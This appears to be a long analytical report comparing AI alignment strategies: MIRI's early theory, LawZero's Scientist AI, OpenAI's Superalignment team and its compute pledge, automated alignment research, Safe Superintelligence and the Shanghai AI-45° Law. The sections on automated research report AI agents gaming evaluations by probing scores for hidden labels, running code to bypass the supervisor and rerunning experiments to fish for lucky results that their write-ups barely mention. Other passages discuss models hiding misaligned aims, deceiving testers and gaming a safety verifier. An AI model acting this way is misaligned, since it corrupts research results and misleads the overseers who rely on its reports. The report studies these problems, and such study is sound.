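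She also disputed MIRI's view that neural networks are too opaque to align. Researchers can read and change every number in a network, which nobody can do with a brain, and gradient descent calculates which changes will improve behaviour. This is a real advantage, but researchers can read billions of numbers without knowing what they mean. Gradient descent also improves only the behaviour that training measures, so it won't correct a model that behaves well in training for the wrong reasons.

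Her best example of progress, learning from human feedback, dates from 2017, in the middle of the years she describes as stalled, although it became practical only with better models. Capable models may therefore be necessary for finishing and testing alignment work but not for starting it.

The years before 2020 are also a poor guide to what a pause would be like. Capability research never stopped, and alignment researchers had no general models to study because nobody had built one. A laboratory that paused today would still have its models. Results such as the MASK finding that models trained with more compute were less honest under pressure suggest that plenty remains to be studied, contrary to Belrose's earlier view that GPT-4 was already about as aligned as anyone could ask.

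The need for feedback is an old objection. An early reader of MIRI's research agenda doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before advanced AI existed, and thought even a primitive prototype would be immensely valuable. MIRI's side replied that a computer certainly helps a chess programmer, but that Shannon made progress without a chess program. *MIRI posts its technical research agenda* claims only that theory done now will make it easier to design aligned systems later.

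### Did safety-first research get a fair trial?

Defenders of early theory reply that few people ever attempted it. MIRI expected its research team to reach 20 people in early 2020. A commenter on its 2024 strategy guessed that only ten to 20 people anywhere had worked out original approaches to the core problem, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. The commenter compared them to the physicists who spent decades looking for the ether, a substance thought to carry light, until Einstein's theory made it unnecessary. The comparison suggests that progress can look impossible to people in a field shortly before it happens.

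A shortage of people is a better excuse for MIRI than a shortage of money. MIRI (2024) reported spending between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, a tiny sum beside a frontier laboratory's budget. But it also said it had not needed to raise funds for some time, and it had $16 million in reserve. MIRI had trouble finding researchers with the unusual mathematical tastes its early work required, and secrecy made the search harder.

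Some of the theory also lasted longer than Belrose allows. In its 2018 fundraiser, MIRI listed a forthcoming paper on "inner alignment", the problem of making the goals a system actually learns match the goals its developers trained it towards. The usual illustration is that evolution selected humans for having children, yet humans invented contraception. Belrose rejects both the analogy and the distinction between the two sets of goals. Yet the idea describes a danger that researchers now try to rule out in real models, that a model hides its own aims behind good behaviour. Theorists described this danger before any language model was capable of it, though their description, while useful, was far from a solution.

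The most important reply for a laboratory is that lessons from weak models may fail on strong ones. Soares compares building advanced AI to launching a space probe, which engineers may be unable to repair after launch. If a model can deceive its testers only above a certain level of ability, years of feedback from weaker models will not show whether a correction works on the stronger one. Belrose accepts that sudden jumps in ability would be very dangerous, but considers them unlikely unless someone creates one by pausing and then resuming with much better hardware. If ability increases in small steps, well-tested systems can help align slightly stronger ones.

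This reply also weakens the case for safety-first sequencing, because studying weak models during a long pause would be of limited use too. MIRI hoped to avoid this problem by developing theory that would apply to any design, but theory produced without any models may transfer even less well than experiments on weak ones. The argument works best against people who think feedback alone is enough.

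The claim that safety-first research failed is different from the claim that it never had the time the strategy requires. There is good evidence that one MIRI programme failed, since MIRI's own leaders said so. Belrose goes further and writes that MIRI's efforts "utterly failed", but Soares was describing one project and was unsure why it failed. By 2024 MIRI was describing alignment research in general as far too slow to prevent disaster. That judgement is about whether the research would finish in time, and it could be correct even if MIRI's approach would eventually have worked.

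No frontier laboratory held back its capability research to wait for MIRI. MIRI's leaders lost hope in their 2017 programme after about three years, whereas Shannon's idea for a chess program took 46 years to become Deep Blue. MIRI's experience shows that a small group could not solve alignment before a large industry built powerful AI. It is weak evidence about what a large group could do if the industry stopped, and the prospects for a company that stops alone are a separate question.

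However, MIRI's lack of time does not show that more time would have helped. If MIRI executed its ideas poorly, another team might succeed with them, and if the subject was just hard, patience might be enough. If the theory was flawed, more years would have been wasted. MIRI conceded in 2018 that its progress rested mostly on abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations, so a patient donor could hardly have told slow progress from none. Anyone who asks the world to wait for alignment research should be able to specify what results to expect after, for example, five years, and what would justify trying something else.

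### LawZero and the Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern deep learning, launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025. In an open letter, Bengio (2026) told researchers he had trained that he had long believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved, until ChatGPT made this impossible. He urged those who put safety first to leave the frontier companies.

LawZero is trying to build a "Scientist AI", which explains and predicts but does not pursue goals. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* traces several dangers of current models to their training as assistants. An assistant learns to please people, so it learns to choose its answers for their effects, which can lead to flattery and to goals that nobody intended. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio also asks whether it is still wise to model AI on human beings, who deceive each other and have moral weaknesses.

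The Scientist AI has two parts, a world model that produces theories that could explain the available data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Suppose an AI agent proposes to delete some of a company's old files, and the company asks the Scientist AI how likely this is to cause serious harm. Two theories fit the evidence equally well. In the first, the company has copies of the files and deletion is harmless. In the second, these are the only copies and the chance of serious harm is 80 per cent. The Scientist AI should answer 40 per cent, and if the company blocks any action with a risk above 1 per cent, the agent can't delete the files. A system that picked the more convenient theory would have allowed the deletion.

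LawZero wants its system to be safe before it is powerful. Training makes an ordinary agent better at achieving its goals, so any mistake in those goals becomes more dangerous as the agent improves, whereas a pure predictor should only become more accurate. LawZero holds that understanding "of arbitrary depth and scope" can exist without any preference about what happens in the world. If so, researchers could establish the system's safety once and then scale it up, as safety-first sequencing requires.

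In 2026 LawZero published a formal safety case for the predictor. The case addresses the risk that the predictor develops hidden goals, and its conclusion depends on assumptions. It does not cover misuse, occasional errors unrelated to hidden goals, or larger systems that use the predictor as a component and act in the world. LawZero is already researching these larger systems.

The Scientist AI design, proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, is most open to doubt in how it separates agents from other systems. The paper treats a chess program as goal-directed because it prefers winning, and a classifier as having no goals. One reader objected that this distinction is too sharp. Someone could train a classifier to rate chess moves, and it would become a chess player as soon as somebody played its top-rated moves. LawZero can answer that training still matters, since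 a predictor that never learned to win has no reason to distort its answers. That protects people who only ask it questions. But a company that connects the predictor to a program that carries out its top-rated plans has built an agent, and the safety case for the predictor no longer settles whether the whole system is safe.

The Scientist AI also has to be capable. If it cannot predict the dangers of an agent's plan, it will not block the plan. LawZero can do its safety work outside the companies that build frontier models, but its guardrail has to keep up with their agents, which takes a great deal of computing power.

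LawZero has much more money than MIRI ever had. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* puts its initial donations at $40 million, and Particle News' *Yoshua Bengio Launches LawZero to Build Non-Agentic Scientist AI* puts them at nearly $30 million, possibly because one figure is in Canadian dollars and the other in US dollars. In February, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported plans for more than 200 staff. In September, LawZero announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany (LawZero, 2026). The money will pay for an office in Berlin and a computing partnership in Canada, according to *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026).

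LawZero can also study capable models, which MIRI could not do in its early years. Particle News reported at the launch that LawZero planned to test the Scientist AI on open-source models for 18 to 24 months before approaching companies and regulators. That period ends between December 2026 and June 2027. No frontier company has agreed to wait for the results, so by then the guardrail may have to screen agents far more capable than any that existed when LawZero began.

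## A separate alignment team: OpenAI's Superalignment

LawZero has to get strong models to test, and computers to run them on, from outside. A safety team inside a frontier company can use the company's own, if the company shares them. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team like this, Superalignment, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It was led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, then its head of alignment. They aimed to finish within four years, but OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months.

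OpenAI thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade and admitted that it had no way to control such a system. Learning from human feedback works only if people can tell good behaviour from bad, which they could not reliably do for a system much smarter than they are. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an interview about the team's plan, describes the first step as building "a trustworthy human-level AI alignment researcher". Many copies of that system would then do the rest of the alignment work.

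To train the automated researcher on tasks that people find hard to judge, OpenAI wanted other AI systems to help judge its work. OpenAI would search the trained researcher for bad behaviour and for worrying patterns inside its network. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to check that its methods caught them. Lead-then-align plans depend on the same step, but Superalignment included no pause in capability research. It ran in parallel with that research, while other staff worked on the safety of current products such as ChatGPT.

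### What 20 per cent meant

OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years. Leike called this "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023). The pledge covered compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not what it would acquire later. A person familiar with the team told Kahn (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, 2024) that nobody had explained how to calculate the amount. It could have been 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent every year, or 1 or 2 per cent a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

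Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute a year when it made the pledge, and that amount then doubled every year. The table shows the share of each year's compute that would have gone to superalignment under two of these readings.

| Year | Total compute | Share at 20 units a year | Share at 5 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 200 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 400 | 5% | 1.25% |
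| 4 | 800 | 2.5% | 0.6% |

Over the four years, the promise amounts to about 5 per cent of all compute on the generous reading and 1.3 per cent on the other. Gan's scenario of laboratories racing at full speed also allocates 5 per cent to safety. If compute grew this fast, OpenAI could have kept its promise and still devoted no larger a share of its compute to alignment than a laboratory in that scenario.

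OpenAI also promised the compute for work on the alignment problem, not specifically for the team. It called the team its main bet but expected many others to contribute, so it could have counted their compute as well. The same difficulties arise when comparing the safety budgets of different laboratories, because a percentage means little until the company says what it is a percentage of, over what period, and which projects count as safety.

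### Weak supervisors and strong students

The team published its best-known experiment in December 2023, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). The experiment tested what happens when a supervisor is less able than the system it supervises. Nobody had a superhuman model to test, so the researchers used a small model in place of the human and a large one in place of the superhuman AI.

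They first trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained the large model on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision. Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the large model recovered:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

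If the small model is right 60 per cent of the time, and the large model is right 90 per cent of the time when trained on correct labels and 75 per cent when trained on the small model's labels, the large model has recovered half the gap. A large model that copied all the small model's errors would recover none of it.

On 22 standard language tasks, large models consistently did better than the models that supervised them. With the weakest supervisor, about as capable as GPT-2, GPT-4 recovered roughly a quarter of the gap between the supervisor's performance and GPT-4's own performance when trained on correct answers. The researchers then changed the training to reward GPT-4 for being confident in its own answers, even when the supervisor disagreed, and it recovered nearly 80 per cent of the gap.

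The results on chess puzzles were more mixed. Large models recovered over 40 per cent of the gap when the supervisor was not much smaller, but almost nothing with the smallest supervisors. Going in small steps, with each model training a slightly larger one, improved the chess results. Many people hope to align superintelligence this way, but it did little for the language tasks and nothing for the third kind of task, predicting which of ChatGPT's answers people would prefer.

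That third task matters most for alignment because learning from human feedback depends on it. Models usually recovered only about 10 per cent of the gap there. Burns and colleagues concluded that current methods would probably work poorly on superhuman models without further research.

They also explained why the real problem could be harder. Their large models had learned from human-written text, which contains many examples of human-level work, but nobody can supply examples of superhuman work. A future model may also be very good at predicting what a human supervisor would say, and learn to say that instead of what it believes. The experiment tests whether weak supervision can bring out what a model knows, but not whether it would still do so if the model had a reason to hide the right answer.

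Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of ten million, which few groups outside OpenAI could have done. But the experiment's design works with any two models of unequal ability, so researchers could do this safety research without waiting for a stronger model. The research also has commercial value, because a company that can get a model's full ability out of poor labels will have a better product.

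### The end of the team

Sutskever sat on OpenAI's board in November 2023 and voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the company rebelled, and Sutskever publicly said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Altman then returned, and Sutskever left the board. In May 2024 Sutskever left the company and Leike resigned. OpenAI then told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs.

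Leike wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked him and wrote that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model.

All of this is on the record, but the more detailed account of the compute comes from about six people who spoke to Kahn anonymously. They said that the team never received close to 20 per cent. It got much less in the company's quarterly budget, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. According to the sources, Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. Five sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, but one disagreed and said it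 had been there from the start.

OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. The sources feared losing their jobs or their equity, since OpenAI's exit agreements at the time let the company take back equity from people who criticised it. Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced this clause and was correcting it.

The central allegation is fairly credible, because the sources agreed about it and Leike had complained of a shortage under his own name. Only OpenAI's internal records could show how large the shortfall was. OpenAI could have argued in early 2024 that most of the compute was due later, but that defence became much weaker once it disbanded the team that was supposed to use the compute.

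### What a separate team can do

A separate team can do research that no product launch depends on, such as the weak-to-strong experiment. A team with a release date might never have run it. Members of a separate team are also freer to reach conclusions that would be awkward for colleagues who have promised to ship a model.

OpenAI's team had its own staff and research problem, but by Kahn's account it never had its own compute budget. It competed for chips in the same quarterly round as everyone else and appealed to managers who had other uses for them. The sources said that Sutskever was the only member with enough influence to win those appeals. If so, the team's access to chips depended on one person staying on good terms with the chief executive.

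A fully funded team would still have lacked control over training and release. In its announcement, OpenAI promised the team a fifth of its compute and set a deadline, but did not mention any say over which models the company built. The company could have used the other four fifths to train a model that nobody knew how to align. The team's members could then have warned management, published their findings or resigned.

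Altman and Brockman seemed to favour a more integrated approach. They wrote of "a very tight feedback loop" and "harmony of safety and capabilities", and put more emphasis on testing the models under development than on theory about later ones. A good argument for this is that researchers who work next to the people training a model can change how they train it, whereas a separate team may write papers that nobody uses. But researchers who are always testing the next release have little time for problems several releases away, and may find it harder to tell a manager to stop.

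Superalignment ran for ten months of a planned four years and was apparently short of compute, so it was not a fair test of whether separate alignment teams work. It is much better evidence of how a pledge of compute can fail. OpenAI publicly promised compute for its most important safety problem, but it never gave the team a way to calculate its share and left allocation to people who needed the same chips for other work.

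### How much research AI can do

The team's four-year timeline would have ended in July 2027. The plan to automate alignment research has continued without the team, and AI systems now do a lot of research at the companies that build them.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measures how much coding agents help with the company's own work. The table gives the paper's estimates of how often agents finished a task without human help, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

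| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs models for users. These are real assignments, so they are more informative than most benchmarks, but researchers presumably choose which tasks to hand over, and they may be getting better at choosing. High-level planning by agents, such as deciding what to study, remained rare in OpenAI's data for January to August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

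*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested something closer to scientific judgement. It gave models eight AI research problems, including choosing pretraining data and making a model resist adversarial prompts. The model being tested could only propose experiments and interpret the results, while a second AI, the same in every run, wrote all the code. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one advanced chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same rules, at least two per problem, and their best attempt on each problem became the standard.

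If the best expert needs 20 hours of computing to reach a certain score and the model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The multiplier of the best models had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results, regardless of how much computing they used, improved more steadily, doubling about every 15 months.

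Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions. They found many that combined or modified known techniques, but none with a component that was new to the literature. The human experts produced none either, which makes the result less damning for the models. Forty hours on one chip may be too little to invent something new, or the problems may not have required it.

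*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test of originality, in which Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a better way of training a model after pretraining. Epoch AI compared their methods with a recent human one in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI had seen the paper on the human method or had internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous assessment, and 15 per cent after an adjustment for how much it slowed training. GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to have copied older techniques. Fable 5's method achieved no real gain.

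Both models reran nearly identical experiments until a run scored better by chance, even though their reasoning stated that this would inflate the results. Fable 5's reruns were, in its own words, "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Two newer models that had probably seen the paper in training still did not match it. This is only one task, but it is the most direct evidence here that AI cannot yet replace the people who come up with new training methods.

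### AI as an alignment researcher

Two studies from Anthropic tried the Superalignment plan more directly. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu, Leike and colleagues gave Claude agents the same problem that Burns and colleagues had studied. The supervisor had half a billion parameters and the student four billion, so each training run took under two hours.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four known methods, the best of which recovered 23 per cent of the gap on a set of chat preferences. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings on a forum, and recovered 97 per cent. The effort took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. The heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers use up to $23,000 of agent time in a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

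The 97 per cent figure somewhat overstates how well the methods work. The agents could submit unlimited answers and see each score, so they were partly fitting the test. Their best method also worked on mathematics and programming problems, but another good one failed on programming. When the researchers tried a third method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

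The agents also cheated. Sometimes they changed a single answer, resubmitted everything and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. On the programming problems, they ran the code to find out whether it worked, so they didn't need the weak supervisor. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers blocked the old ones.

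In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner made it harder for AI agents to cheat. They had Claude Opus 4.8 agents reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models, such as deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each kind for up to 48 hours. The agents never saw the test questions, a second AI checked their code for shortcuts, and the operating system blocked their access to one further benchmark. The researchers also kept the safety tax low by rejecting any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

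The agents' top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten problems, and the improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the problems, the researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Anthropic says it did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training, which a laboratory would need to know before using such a method in a product.

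These studies show that part of the 2023 plan is feasible. Agents can now run many useful alignment experiments for about $4 to $22 an hour. The evidence is less encouraging on whether an automated researcher can be trustworthy, which OpenAI also wanted. Chen and colleagues got reliable work by building a system in which they did not have to trust the agents.

### Do tasks with clear scores come first?

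Cotton-Barratt worried that laboratories would automate capability research before safety research because capability is easier to score. The 2026 results partly support this. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule in four of their tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. An older model's multiplier fell by a similar proportion, but with so few tasks neither drop was statistically significant.

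But a clear score is not enough. Epoch AI's task had one, and the models failed. OpenAI's agents were also among their worst at writing code that serves models to users, though such code is fairly easy to test. The agents in the weak-to-strong study had a clear score, but they could also make hundreds of cheap attempts and only had to beat a week of tuning by two people. Agents do best when they can try many variations of known ideas and quickly find out which work.

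Some alignment research fits that description, including the problems chosen for both Anthropic studies, but a lot of it does not. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gives the examples of forecasting the risks of future systems and detecting deception, which requires working out what a model believes and intends. Nobody can score such work automatically, so someone has to judge in advance which projects are worth doing.

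Baig and colleagues tested that judgement on 92 pairs of safety research proposals, in each of which experienced researchers had picked the better one. Other researchers would agree with these picks an estimated 77 per cent of the time, and Claude Fable 5 agreed 60 per cent of the time. Chance agreement would be 50 per cent, and with only 92 pairs the model's result has a margin of error of about ten points, so it may have been hardly better than guessing.

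This seems to conflict with another finding by Chen and colleagues, that agents did no better starting from an experienced researcher's idea than from their own. But an agent with a score doesn't need good judgement about proposals, because it can try 150 and keep the best. Without a score, a poor choice of project can waste months before anyone notices.

Mistakes are also harder to catch in alignment. If an agent exaggerates how much a technique improves a model's mathematics, the next team to use it will probably find out. But if it exaggerates how much a technique reduces deception, the laboratory may end up with a model that passes its tests and still deceives people. The inflated write-ups that Owen and Bye describe would therefore be more dangerous in alignment than in capability research.

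An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose a capability project and a safety project each take ten months. Eight months of the capability work can be clearly scored, but only five months of the safety work can, and agents make the scored parts ten times faster. The capability project now takes 2.8 months and the safety project 5.5. If the laboratory had been moving at its fastest safe speed in the margin model, where safety only just keeps up, it would now be moving at almost twice its new safe speed.

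More compute for safety would help at first, since it can now run AI researchers as well as experiments. But even an unlimited number of agents could not finish the safety project in less than five months, because the unscored half would still need human judgement. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck to shift to designing good measures of alignment. Each new measure would let agents do some of the work that now needs human judgement. Until then, the laboratory could keep the two projects at the same pace only by slowing the capability work.

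## Both in tandem: Safe Superintelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Google DeepMind

In June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever announced Safe Superintelligence, a company that would work on safety and capability as parts of one problem. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese non-profit, wants safety and capability to rise at the same rate. Google DeepMind is developing safety measures that it could add to its existing training methods at short notice. All three promise to advance safety and capability together, but they differ greatly in how much they have said publicly about what that means.

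| | How it judges whether safety is keeping up | What it plans to do if safety falls behind | What it has published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Not public | Not public | A short statement of aims |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Safety scores compared with capability scores, and thresholds for particular dangers | Test more, then halt | Position papers, a trained model and risk assessments |
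| Google DeepMind | Tests for dangerous capabilities, and attempts to break the safeguards | Tighten security and restrict use | A research plan and a safety policy |

### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever founded the company with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, a former AI executive at Apple (Hetzner, 2024). In its founding statement, Safe Superintelligence said it would advance capabilities as fast as possible while "making sure our safety always remains ahead". In the margin model, that means moving at the fastest safe speed, which a company can do only if it knows what that speed is. The statement does not specify whether the company's safeguards must be adequate only for the current model or also for the next one.

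The company plans only one product, a safe superintelligence, so that it can avoid product cycles and protect its safety work from short-term commercial pressure. This addresses a real problem. Jan Leike complained that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety, and in Gan's full-speed scenario customers take up 45 per cent of a laboratory's compute. A company without customers can use that compute for research, but the research could still be nearly all on capability, and the statement specifies no share for safety. The company must also satisfy its investors, who had put in $7 billion by August 2026, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026).

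A company with no products also learns nothing from users. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever softened his plan to go straight to superintelligence. He said the company would release it gradually even if it kept to that plan, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. He also gave two reasons for possibly releasing something sooner. Superintelligence might take a long time to arrive, and an earlier release would help the world prepare and let the company learn how safe and robust its system was. The second reason resembles OpenAI's case for learning from deployment. It suggests Sutskever does not expect internal tests to settle whether safety is ahead. But once the company has users, it will face some of the pressure it was founded to avoid.

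By late 2026, the public knew more about the company's resources than about its research. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reported that the company gained access to Nvidia's newest computing platform in July. *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), said the deal should increase the company's compute tenfold within 12 months. Ifeng also noted that the company had no revenue, that only 33 people listed it as their employer on LinkedIn, and that Gross had left in 2025. Globes suggested in August that a first product might be close. FutureSearch later wrote that the rumoured launch had not happened, and counted 28 months of silence about the company's work. It put the chance of any release or announcement before 2027 at 8 per cent.

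No published test shows whether the company's safety is ahead of its capability. According to Ifeng, Nvidia made the deal after seeing some of the confidential research, but a chip supplier with a stake in the company's growth is not an independent judge of its safety. The new compute will also make the promise harder to keep. A tenfold increase in a year is much faster than the fourfold growth in Gan's example, and safety research will fall behind unless it can use the extra chips as well as capability research can. Sutskever has since supported pacing AI development, but the company has not said what would make it slow down.

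### The AI-45° Law

In *Towards AI-45° Law*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024) at the Shanghai AI Laboratory plot AI capability on the horizontal axis of a graph and safety on the vertical one. They argue that both should ideally improve at the same rate, so that AI development follows a 45-degree line. They call the present situation "crippled AI" because capability has advanced much faster than safety, leaving AI far below that line.

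The "law" is a recommendation, not a description of how AI develops, and it allows some departures from the line. *R²AI*, a later paper from the same laboratory, says that a temporary dip below the line is tolerable but a lasting one is dangerous. It also warns that rising above the line may hold back innovation unnecessarily.

Yang and colleagues add two boundaries below the line. A red line marks dangers that could be catastrophic and irreversible. From the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings on preventing AI catastrophes, they take five examples: AI that copies or improves itself without permission, seeks power, helps people develop weapons, carries out cyberattacks, or deceives people. A yellow line gives early warning that a system is getting close to such a danger. Models below the yellow line need only basic testing, but once a model crosses it, developers must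 provide stronger evidence that the model is safe.

Yang and colleagues describe a three-layer ladder to show how safety could keep up with capability. They model it on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's account of causal reasoning, which distinguishes noticing that two things go together, predicting what an action will change, and imagining what would have happened otherwise.

- **Approximate alignment** corresponds to noticing patterns. A model learns from examples of good answers, or developers remove the influence of harmful data.
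- **The intervenable layer** corresponds to acting and observing the result. People or other AI systems check a model's reasoning and correct it, using methods such as learning from human feedback.
- **The reflectable layer** corresponds to imagining alternatives. A model considers what would have happened if it had chosen differently, and revises its decision.

Yang and colleagues expect more autonomous systems to rely more on the reflectable layer. A system that only has to perceive its surroundings accurately needs none of it. This is a sensible way to organise research, but it doesn't tell a laboratory how much reflection a model of a given capability needs, and the laboratory would have to know that to stay on the line.

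The red and yellow lines have proved easier to apply. A threshold for cyberattacks can be useful even if nobody knows how to measure safety as a whole. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, released a voluntary risk management framework for other developers. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the framework recommends predicting a model's capabilities before development, assessing its safety before release and monitoring it afterwards. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies the two lines to seven dangers, including cyberattacks, biological weapons, deception and self-replication. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated that assessment in February, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists a second version of the framework.

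### How the laboratory trained SafeWork-R1

In *SafeWork-R1* (2025), the Shanghai AI Laboratory tried to raise safety and capability together in a real model. It started from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model that handles text and images. It also trained three judging models, or verifiers, to score answers for safety, human values and sound knowledge. The training had four stages:

1. The model imitated long, worked-out solutions to problems, so that it learned to reason before answering.
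2. The model practised by reinforcement learning, first on general problems alone and then on general, safety and values problems together. The reward combined scores for attention to the image, helpfulness, format and success at the particular task.
3. Further reinforcement learning favoured shorter reasoning on general problems. Reasoning models often write out dangerous details before giving a safe final answer, so the laboratory expected brevity to help safety as well as speed.
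4. The model learned to search for information and to report how confident it was. On four sets of search questions, the share of answers that were confident but wrong fell from 43 to 8 per cent, while accuracy rose from 26 to 43 per cent.

In the second stage, the laboratory trained for capability first because it had observed that models tended to forget their safety training when they later trained on harder problems. It also expected a more capable model to understand dangerous situations better. The 45° path was therefore stepped rather than straight, with a gain in capability followed by a gain in both capability and safety.

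The table shows some of the results, in per cent.

| Test | Base model | SafeWork-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench (harmful requests with images) | 70.4 | 92.0 |
| MSSBench (requests whose safety depends on the image) | 53.8 | 74.8 |
| SIUO (harmless words and images that are dangerous together) | 38.2 | 90.5 |
| XSTest (answers harmless questions that sound dangerous) | 91.2 | 99.2 |
| **Average of these safety tests** | **63.4** | **89.2** |
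| **Average of five capability tests** | **61.2** | **68.9** |
| IFEval (follows precise instructions) | 86.3 | 74.9 |

The laboratory's headline figure is an average safety gain of 46.54 per cent over the base model. This must be a relative gain, because the average in the table rose by only 25.8 percentage points. That rise is 41 per cent of the starting score, so the headline figure probably covers a slightly different set of tests. SIUO alone accounts for about half of the 25.8 points. The XSTest result is encouraging, because safety training often makes models refuse innocent questions, and SafeWork-R1 refused fewer than before.

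On capability, the laboratory reports an average relative gain of 13.45 per cent across seven tests. The biggest improvement was on Olympiad problems in mathematics and science, where the score rose from 40.4 to 59.9. But the model became much worse at following precise instructions, with its IFEval score falling from 86.3 to 74.9. The laboratory describes this as "no significant drop", which is hard to accept when it counts a 7.7-point rise elsewhere as a substantial improvement. Adding IFEval to the five capability tests reduces the average gain from 7.7 points to 4.5.

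The results show that one training process can improve both safety and reasoning. Safety training may still have weakened the model's reasoning, because extensive reasoning training could have hidden the loss. To measure any safety tax, the laboratory would have to compare SafeWork-R1 with a copy that had the same reasoning training but no safety training.

Its experiment on a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters comes a little closer, since that model could already reason. Harmful answers on one test fell from 62 to 0.2 per cent. Scores rose from 67.1 to 74.2 on a mathematics competition and fell by about one point on each of two other reasoning tests. These results are far better than those in *Safety Tax*, where training on short refusals roughly halved a model's reasoning accuracy. However, this model too was trained on general problems along with the safety ones.

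The laboratory also tested SafeWork-R1 with prompts designed to get round its safeguards. In attacks spread over several messages, the share of harmless responses rose from 61 to 90 per cent. The safety verifier that had rewarded the model during training also judged these responses, so the model may partly have learned to produce responses that the verifier scores well. When researchers read some of the conversations, they found harmful answers to which the verifier had given too low a harm score.

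SafeWork-R1 also tests the law only on the last part of a model's development. Another company had already done the pretraining, which gave the base model most of its ability.

### What a 45° line measures

*R²AI* relies on a chart of leading models from a public leaderboard, where they score higher on capability than on safety. In *Position*, which presents the same argument, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) run both axes from 0.5 to 0.9 and draw the 45° line between them. A 45° line on a map has a clear meaning because both axes measure distance. Safety and capability have no common unit, so using the same numbers on both axes doesn't make a point of safety worth a point of capability.

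Suppose a laboratory replaces an old model with a new one that scores 80 per cent on a capability test, up from 60. On a safety test with 100 questions, the old model passes 50 and the new one 65. The safety score has risen by 15 points, compared with 20 for capability, and the new model is below the line.

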